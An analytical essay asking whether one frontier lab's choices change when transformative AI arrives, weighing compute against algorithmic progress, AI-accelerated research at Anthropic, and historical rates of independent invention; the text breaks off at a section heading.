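# Does it matter which lab builds transformative AI if computing power sets the timing?

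## The question and the ideas it rests on

Several companies are trying to build transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many people in the field fear that such a system could escape human control or give great power to someone who misuses it, so it seems to matter a good deal who builds it and how fast. One argument holds that any single company's choice matters much less than it seems, because the date depends mainly on the supply of computing power, which no single company controls. On this view, several companies could build the system, so if one stays out, another will build it at about the same time, and if one races, the date will hardly change.

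Parts of this argument come from inside the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. In an interview with Time magazine, quoted by Firstpost, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Kaplan saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors pressed on. In the current version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to put protections in place while the rest continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, but looks likely enough to prepare for.

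Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and also on the societies that govern it. He rejects the view that AI is like a throw of dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. He accepts one premise of the argument above, that a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it, that how each of them builds it matters enormously. Whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards around it. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

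Kaplan and Amodei can both be right, because Kaplan's remark is about whether the technology arrives and Amodei's is mostly about what kind of technology arrives. To say how much one company's choice changes, we have to consider these questions separately and then put the answers on a common scale.

### Terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

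- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

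The definition concerns only a system's effects on the world, so the system need not be conscious or have the full range of human abilities. That makes it looser than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and looser still than "superintelligence", an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every domain. A system that transformed science but was poor at everything else would count. The threshold is still high, and people often misjudge it. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who met the short definition misunderstood it. The threshold is also imprecise enough that two observers could disagree by a year or more about when a system crossed it, so "the date" and "the first lab" are both simplifications.

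A frontier lab is a company that can train models at or near the current best. In early December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their order depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, placed Google's newest model third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Google's models took the top three places on the text ranking of the site Arena, and Meta's took fourth.

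Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. More compute generally yields more capable models, but so does algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. The two effects multiply, so in Anthropic's illustration, threefold growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency gives a ninefold gain in effective scale. Half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from method. The claim that compute sets the date therefore holds only if method matters less than this, or if method improves at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments.

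A careful lab is a frontier lab that gives safety more weight than its likely replacement would. The term is used here as an assumption, not as a judgment of any company. Anthropic says it is such a lab, and others dispute this. In November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

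### Comparison with a replacement

If we give a lab that builds transformative AI all the credit for a good outcome, or all the blame for a disaster, we assume that nobody else would have built it. Writers on career choice discussed the same mistake earlier. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an entry on replaceability that quotes an example from Benjamin Todd. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job, so the surgeon's true effect is smaller.

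How much smaller depends on the other surgeon. Suppose the next candidate would have saved 97 of the 100 patients. The first surgeon's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens and what would have happened without them, is then three lives. That is far fewer than 100, but it still matters. If the hospital would have taken a year to fill the post, the impact also includes the patients the first surgeon saved during that year. So a replacement can start later, do the work differently, or both.

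For an AI lab, the replacement is whoever would do the work if that lab did not. If a lab withdrew, its chance of being first would spread over its rivals, and some of its staff and chips would go to them too, so the lab should be compared with a weighted mixture of those rivals. A careful lab that finishes first could do a lot of good if a reckless lab would otherwise have won, but it changes nothing if the winner would have been equally careful.

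Making the right comparison takes some imagination, because removing one actor changes what the others do. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the EA Forum, tries this for the field's early history. Some people blame the first writers on AI risk for speeding up AI by inspiring the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The essay agrees that these companies accelerated progress but objects that they also brought a concern with safety. It then imagines a history in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never spoke to Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman, who went on to lead those companies. The story compares two whole histories, as the question requires, though it isn't evidence of what would really have happened.

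The counterfactual impact of several labs acting together can also differ from the sum of their individual impacts. Suppose two labs would reach transformative AI in the same month, with a third lab a year behind them. If one of the first two withdrew, the date would not change, but if both did, transformative AI would arrive a year later. So even if no single lab's choice would change the timing much, an agreement among labs could.

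### A formula with three terms

The effect of a careful lab's choice is the sum of three parts:

> Impact = (value of a month of delay × months of delay caused) + (change in the chance that the careful lab is first × difference in the chance of a good outcome between it and its replacement) + (effect on how everyone else behaves)

The unit is percentage points of the chance that the arrival of transformative AI goes well. A choice that makes it arrive sooner counts as negative delay.

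A delay is valuable only if someone uses the extra time. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use it for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their makers and users intend. Amodei also argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have been nearly pointless, because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. The value of a delay therefore depends on when it comes.

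The months in the formula are months of delay for the world, which can be far fewer than the months one lab waits. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Nolan describes it as a delay in training the company's next model, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in releasing one, along with limits on its use by employees. The difference matters because a lab can still use a model it has already trained, but not released, for research. Even a full six-week stop in training may delay the world by less than six weeks. If the lab that stops is one month ahead of its nearest rival, the rival reaches transformative AI one month after the leader would have, so the world gains one month and the lab that stopped loses first place. A clause in Anthropic's policy reflects this. If the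 company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.

The second term follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the careful lab is first, *g* the chance of a good outcome if it is, and *r* the chance of a good outcome if the replacement is first instead. The overall chance of a good outcome is *pg* + (1 − *p*)*r*, so raising *p* by some amount raises the total by that amount times (*g* − *r*). With invented numbers, if *g* is 85%, *r* is 80%, and the lab raises *p* from 10% to 30%, the overall chance rises from 80.5% to 81.5%. The gain is small because the increase in *p* and the difference between *g* and *r* are both well below one. The calculation also depends on the strong assumption that the first lab's system largely decides how things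 turn out. If several labs arrive within weeks of each other and all of their systems spread, which lab is first matters less.

The third term covers changes in what other labs and governments do. Amodei expects a successful careful lab to pull its competitors towards safer practice, which he calls a race to the top. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the same success also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He thinks the first effect doesn't make up for the second, because he considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" still far too low. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a lab in the lead has more influence on the others but also accelerates the field. To avoid double counting, the months that rivals gain or lose because of the lab belong in the first term, and the third covers other effects, such as better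 testing, new laws, or a frightened competitor's neglect of safety.

This example combines the terms, using invented numbers. A careful lab decides to race, which raises its chance of being first by 20 points. It is 5 points safer than its replacement, so the second term is 20% of 5 points, or +1.0. Racing also brings the date forward by two months, and each month subtracts 0.3 points, so the first term is −0.6. The sum is +0.4 points, which slightly favors racing before counting any effect on others.

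| Months by which the lab brings the date forward | First term | Second term | Sum before effects on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed date) | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |

The result changes sign at three and a third months, and it is just as sensitive to the assumed difference in safety. At two months, racing does more good than harm only if the lab is more than 3 points safer than its replacement, and a lab that wrongly believes it is safer does harm by racing. A third term of half a point, positive or negative, would outweigh either of the lower two sums in the table.

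In the top row, compute alone sets the date. A fixed date removes the first term but leaves the other two. In this example, it even makes the lab's choice matter more, since racing no longer brings the date forward. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith use a fixed date as a reason to build: "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

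The argument needs two more premises to get from a fixed date to the conclusion that one lab's choice changes little. One is that the second term is close to zero, either because no lab can change its chance of being first by much or because the labs would build about equally safe systems. The other is that competitors and governments would behave much the same whatever the lab did. Anthropic's case for not pausing alone requires the first premise to be false, since a pause by one developer can leave the world less safe only if the developers who carry on are worse.

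## How far computing power sets the date

The claim that computing power sets the date starts from a pattern AI developers have relied on for years. Training a model with more computing power makes it better, and developers can predict roughly how much better.

### From chips to capability

Training a language model takes a very large amount of arithmetic. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, chips calculate the model's guess at the next fragment of a text, compare it with the fragment that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly so that the guess would have been better. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments, which they call tokens. The work comes to about six operations per parameter per token:

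> training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, and a long training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 50,000 H100s would finish the training in 58 days.

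Developers measure the result of pretraining by the model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That is a small improvement for ten times the spending, but it is predictable, and companies kept paying because the models became much more useful as the loss fell.

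*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives a clear example of algorithmic progress. The DeepMind team found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but it had a quarter as many parameters, trained on about four times as much text, and did better on most tests. Researchers measure a gain like this by how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Multiplying physical compute by this factor gives effective compute, which most compute-based forecasts track.

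After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss leaves out everything this second stage adds, which is one of the drawbacks that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds in using loss to measure progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score, and on Epoch's own scale OpenAI's GPT-5 stands at 150. The contrast among some of OpenAI's earlier models is sharper:

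| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, both outscore it. Their advantage also required compute, since reinforcement learning and long answers run on the same chips. But ranking these models by their pretraining alone would have put them in the wrong order.

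### Forecasts built on compute

The best-known attempt to turn this relationship into a date is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them. The estimates of the number of operations drew on biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, and the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors together performed perhaps 10^41. Other estimates, based on neural networks with about the processing power of a brain, mostly fell in between. With assumptions about chip prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, Cotra arrived at a median date of about 2050, and in 2022 brought it forward to about 2040.

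Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). As AI does more of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms, effective compute grows faster, which makes AI better at that work. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

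It is too early to judge either forecast's final date, but one of Cotra's inputs has held up poorly. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which would halve it in under five months. Over six years, a given amount of compute would become about five times as effective under Cotra's assumption, and more than 40,000 times as effective at Ho's rate if that rate had held throughout. The second figure deserves little weight because it extends a recent estimate over a long period, but even a much smaller error of this kind moves a forecast by many years.

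Davidson's feedback loop has held up better. In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI was already greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, far earlier than 2050, though Cotra does not present this as a settled forecast.

### Chips, methods and the pace at Anthropic

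The supply of chips is growing quickly, though less quickly than it did. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for the H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same nine-month doubling in the computing power of the most powerful AI supercomputers and attributed it to both more chips and better ones. Both also contributed to the growth in Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, when the number of chips rose by about 65% and their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent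 of two million H100s.

The 50,000 chips in the example above are a fortieth of that quarter's shipments. A run of 10^26 operations is therefore well within the reach of several companies, and it is larger than many frontier models needed. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

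backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to a clarification in a Twitter discussion, the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. This gap matters because those are the models nearest to transformative AI.

Rough arithmetic supports Kaplan's general point. Suppose a lab's training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, while its methods improve sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and methods account for about two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If training compute quadrupled each year, methods would still account for 56%.

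These shares probably overstate the contribution of methods a little, because some improvements help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26, so the company records a gain of a little over threefold. But if it used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, matching the result with 2025 methods might take only 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. The rest of the recorded gain depended on the larger run. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small in practice, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

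METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence about pace. METR, an outside evaluation group, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

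The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling but concedes that the public models alone would also be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

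The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the cause. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be a delayed version of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. Epoch found a speed-up on three of four measures, and the best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models that was two to three times as steep. It found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a coding test with few attempts and no outside tools.

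METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and its reasons for thinking AI now sustains that acceleration are redacted. The public evidence for the 80% share is therefore weak. But METR and nostalgebraist both attribute the faster pace to something other than faster growth in training compute, and this matters most for the premise that computing power sets the date.

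### Algorithmic progress needs compute too

Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that better methods come from experiments, which run on chips. Kaplan, who thinks methods have dominated, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If research compute limits how fast methods improve, compute might still set the date through experiments rather than the final training run.

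Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this case with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

> rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Doubling a lab's labour alone makes its methods improve about 46% faster. Doubling its research compute alone makes them improve about 37% faster, and doubling both makes them improve twice as fast.

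Now suppose AI makes a lab's researchers *K* times as productive. They have more ideas to test, so an extra chip is worth more to them, and the lab has a reason to give them more chips. If extra chips cost no more than earlier ones, the lab does best to increase research compute *K*-fold too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and chips for 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI's own work and 36% to the additional research compute, with 20% left for other causes. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

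The assumption about cost is the easiest to challenge. A lab can only expand research compute by buying scarce chips or by taking them from training runs and paying customers, and each additional chip is likely to cost more. If the cost of an additional chip rises by a factor of 2^*m* each time research compute doubles, the lab expands research compute by a factor of *K*^(0.55/(0.55 + *m*)), and labour's share of the speed-up becomes (0.55 + *m*)/(1 + *m*). If the cost doubles with each doubling of research compute, *m* is 1 and labour's share is about 78%. The share reaches 80% if the cost rises by a factor of about 2.4 with each doubling.

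Tadepalli found a similar threshold, about 2.5, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. Costs that steep seem possible, since several labs are bidding for a chip supply that grows 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli's argument about the exponents is stronger. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, and spend more on research compute than on staff, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55, which would reduce AI's share further.

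A bigger weakness is that Tadepalli has no figures for the rise in Anthropic's research compute and infers it from the company's incentives. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but research compute could still have grown faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues instead that only labour growth has accelerated, but gives no data on research compute either. One researcher whom METR interviewed, quoted by Barlark, described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", which is at least consistent with demand for chips. Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A series of such snapshots could settle the question.

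Until then, how much AI helps researchers is an indirect check. If methods supplied half of the earlier growth in effective compute, they must improve three times as fast to double that growth without training compute growing any faster. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Under Tadepalli's formula, a threefold speed-up takes about 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times the labour if research compute triples too. Cotra, who gives labour and research compute equal weight and allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, estimates that AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

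If numbers that high are accurate, research compute is unlikely to have expanded much, because the two together would have produced more progress than METR measured. But such self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

AI's direct share may be anywhere from Tadepalli's 44% to METR's 80%, and the public evidence doesn't narrow the range much. The disagreement matters most for what happens when chips run short. If a lab's researchers become three times as productive and it can't get more research compute, the formula predicts progress 1.8 times as fast, not three times, so the shortage would hold progress back without stopping it. Davidson reads the evidence similarly. He rejects the strong view that progress can never outrun the growth of compute, because labour has already sped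 progress up about twofold, but he still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later.

### Three versions of the premise

People who say that compute sets the date may mean any of these:

- **Compute fixes the date.** Transformative AI arrives when the world has enough chips, and nothing a lab does will move the date by much.
- **Compute sets the earliest date.** No method would work with fewer chips than some minimum. Once the chips exist, labs decide how soon they put them to use.
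- **Compute is one input among several.** More chips bring the date forward, but so do better methods and more research labour, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the others.

The evidence counts heavily against the first version. Models with similar pretraining can differ in capability, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without a faster rise in compute. Labs also choose how to use the chips they have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate, by about a year, even with the same number of chips in the world. Their estimate comes from a model and concerns a policy for AI companies together, not one lab acting alone.

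The second version is harder to dismiss. Transformative AI must require some minimum amount of compute, and methods that work only at large scale are a reason to think this minimum could matter. But we lack evidence that the world has yet to reach it. Kaplan's figures suggest that frontier models need less compute than outsiders believed, and backslashN worries that international agreements that monitor only the largest clusters may therefore already be inadequate. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR also observed no bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. If the world already has enough chips, the date depends on the labs even under the second version.

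The third version fits best, and it still gives compute a large role. Under the formula, halving research compute across the whole field would cut the rate of software progress to 73% of its current level, before counting the effect of smaller training runs. A shock to the chip supply could therefore change the date substantially. One company's decision would have a much smaller effect, because each company has only part of the field's chips and researchers.

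### If one lab closes

Suppose a lab with 25% of the field's research compute and 25% of its research staff closes. Suppose also that the field's rate of progress depends on its total labour and total research compute, with the same exponents as before. If the lab's chips and staff both sit idle, the rate falls to 0.75^0.55 × 0.75^0.45, or 75% of its previous level. If rivals hire the staff but the chips sit idle, it falls to 0.75^0.45, or about 88%. If rivals take over both, it hardly changes.

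To turn these rates into months, suppose also that transformative AI would otherwise be 24 months away. The third column of the table shows the result if all the remaining progress comes from better methods. The last column shows the result if a third of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which the closure does not affect.

| What happens to the lab's resources | Rate of software progress | Delay if all progress is software | Delay if a third is training compute |
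|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and staff sit idle | 75% | 8.0 months | 4.8 months |
| Staff sit idle, rivals use the chips | 85% | 4.1 months | 2.6 months |
| Chips sit idle, rivals hire the staff | 88% | 3.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Rivals take over both | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The lower rows are more realistic than the first, since rivals want both chips and staff. But even two or three months would matter in the formula for a lab's impact, where the result in the example changed sign at three and a third months.

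The weak part of this calculation is the assumption of a single pool, because labs guard their results. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping other developers move faster. A single pool implies that every lab learns at once what the others discover and that none repeats another's experiments. When labs work in secret, they duplicate much of each other's research, so closing a lab that is behind might not delay transformative AI even if its chips were never used again. If the leading lab closed, the delay would depend on how far behind the next one was.

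Pooling can also understate the effect of a closure. AI now does a good part of the research, so a lab with better models than its rivals gets more research labour out of the same number of people. A lab that closes might have 25% of the chips but, counting its AI systems, 40% of the field's effective labour. If both sit idle, progress falls to about 66% of its former rate instead of 75%.

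## How often inventions have a second inventor, and how long a replacement takes

The history of invention gives some idea of how long rivals would take to replace a leading lab, because many inventors had an independent rival. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had never worked on the problem, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

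Sociologists call a discovery or invention a multiple if two or more people make it independently, and a singleton if only one person or team makes it. The more common multiples are, the easier it should be to replace any one inventor.

### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?* that the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases by 1961, and that the psychologist Dean Simonton later found 1,434 in a decade of searching by hand. Merton concluded that multiples are the norm and that singletons, discoveries made by only one person, need the explanation. In this view, many singletons would have been multiples if the first discoverer hadn't published before the others finished. Merton also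 pointed to scientists' anxiety about priority, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among his more plausible arguments. Scientists would have little reason to hurry if they didn't expect a rival to get there soon.

The lists prove that multiples happen, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many discoveries had only one discoverer. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be 74% of all discoveries if they were drawn from 200, but less than 0.1% if they were drawn from 200,000. The lists also miss cases. The New York Times reported on a result that researchers had found at least 16 times since the 1950s, each time believing it was new.

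Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. We therefore don't know how many people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton warned that if a funder cuts the number of researchers to save money, a discovery that looked inevitable may not arrive for a long time.

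Simonton's statistical model offers a way round the missing singletons. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery. The number who make it then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance that exactly *k* people succeed is

> P(*k*) = *μ*^*k* × e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

where *μ* is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. If *μ* is 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, two people make 18%, and three or more make 8%. Of the discoveries that anyone makes, 42% are multiples.

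Under the model, triples should be *μ*/3 times as common as doubles, and singletons should be 2/*μ* times as common as doubles. A list of multiples is therefore enough to estimate *μ* and, from it, the number of singletons.

Real multiples don't follow this curve. Li and colleagues examined Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures and 624 cases they identified themselves. In all four sets, discoveries with many independent discoverers were much more common than the Poisson model predicts. One likely reason is that some problems attract far more people than others. The discoverers may also influence one another, which would break the model's assumption of independence.

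Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 950 obscure possible discoveries with an average of 0.05 discoverers each, and 50 prominent ones with an average of three. We would expect about 53 discoveries with one discoverer, 12 with two and 11 with three. Someone who had data only on those with two or three discoverers and assumed a single Poisson curve would estimate that nine had one discoverer instead of 53, and would greatly exaggerate how common multiple discovery is.

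Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. To build their collection of multiples, they used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on. They counted disruptive papers as multiples if the papers displaced the same earlier work, as Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. But *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) showed that the index can fail for papers that report simultaneous discoveries. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass cites a rival paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, and that one citation moves Higgs's paper from the top 1.3% of the index to the bottom 0.1%.

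The long tail also appears in the datasets that don't use the index, so this criticism doesn't undermine it. The claim of inevitability is less secure, because testing it requires a count of the breakthroughs that had only one discoverer, and we can't infer that count from the shape of the distribution among multiples.

### Rates for ordinary research

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies that take a whole population of research and look for results that more than one person reached independently. The oldest is Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of these, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened on their current project. Clancy reasons that if people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a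 whole project is about 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist would have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once after about 40 projects, which is consistent with the career figure.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally deposit each result there before publication. The deposit usually stays confidential until the paper comes out, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein independently. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. This is probably the most reliable of the estimates because the database holds almost all the field's results, although few fields have targets that are so easy to identify and compare.

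Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, tracked technical terms as they entered that field. According to Clancy, 3,488 terms first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in at least one later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. That figure overstates independent discovery, because the same authors sometimes wrote several of the papers. Painter and colleagues checked for this with five terms that appeared in every later year, including "epigenome" and "exome". Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 shared no authors and did not cite one another. But these terms already existed elsewhere in science, so the innovation was only to bring them into evolutionary medicine.

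Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed, or less than 0.04%. This count is a poor guide to how common twins are, because the method only detects a pair if each paper has at least five citations and at least three articles with accessible full text cite both. If only 1% of PubMed's papers could have qualified, the rate among them would be 3.7%.

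Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of 0.02%.

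An interference requires two people to apply for a patent on the same invention, so the count omits everyone who gave up after learning of a rival. Inventors also have less to gain from coming second than scientists do, because science can share credit among several teams but the patent system does not, as Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge. Clancy therefore also looks at how often patent examiners rejected a later application because an earlier patent showed it was not new. Examiners cited about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents in this way. At most about 57% of these rejections seem to have ended the whole application, which suggests that later applicants reinvented up to 8% of patented inventions within a decade. The true share may be lower, because some of those applicants may have adapted an invention they already knew about.

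The estimates in these studies differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but none suggests that an ordinary paper or patent is likely to have an independent duplicate.

### Rates for major inventions

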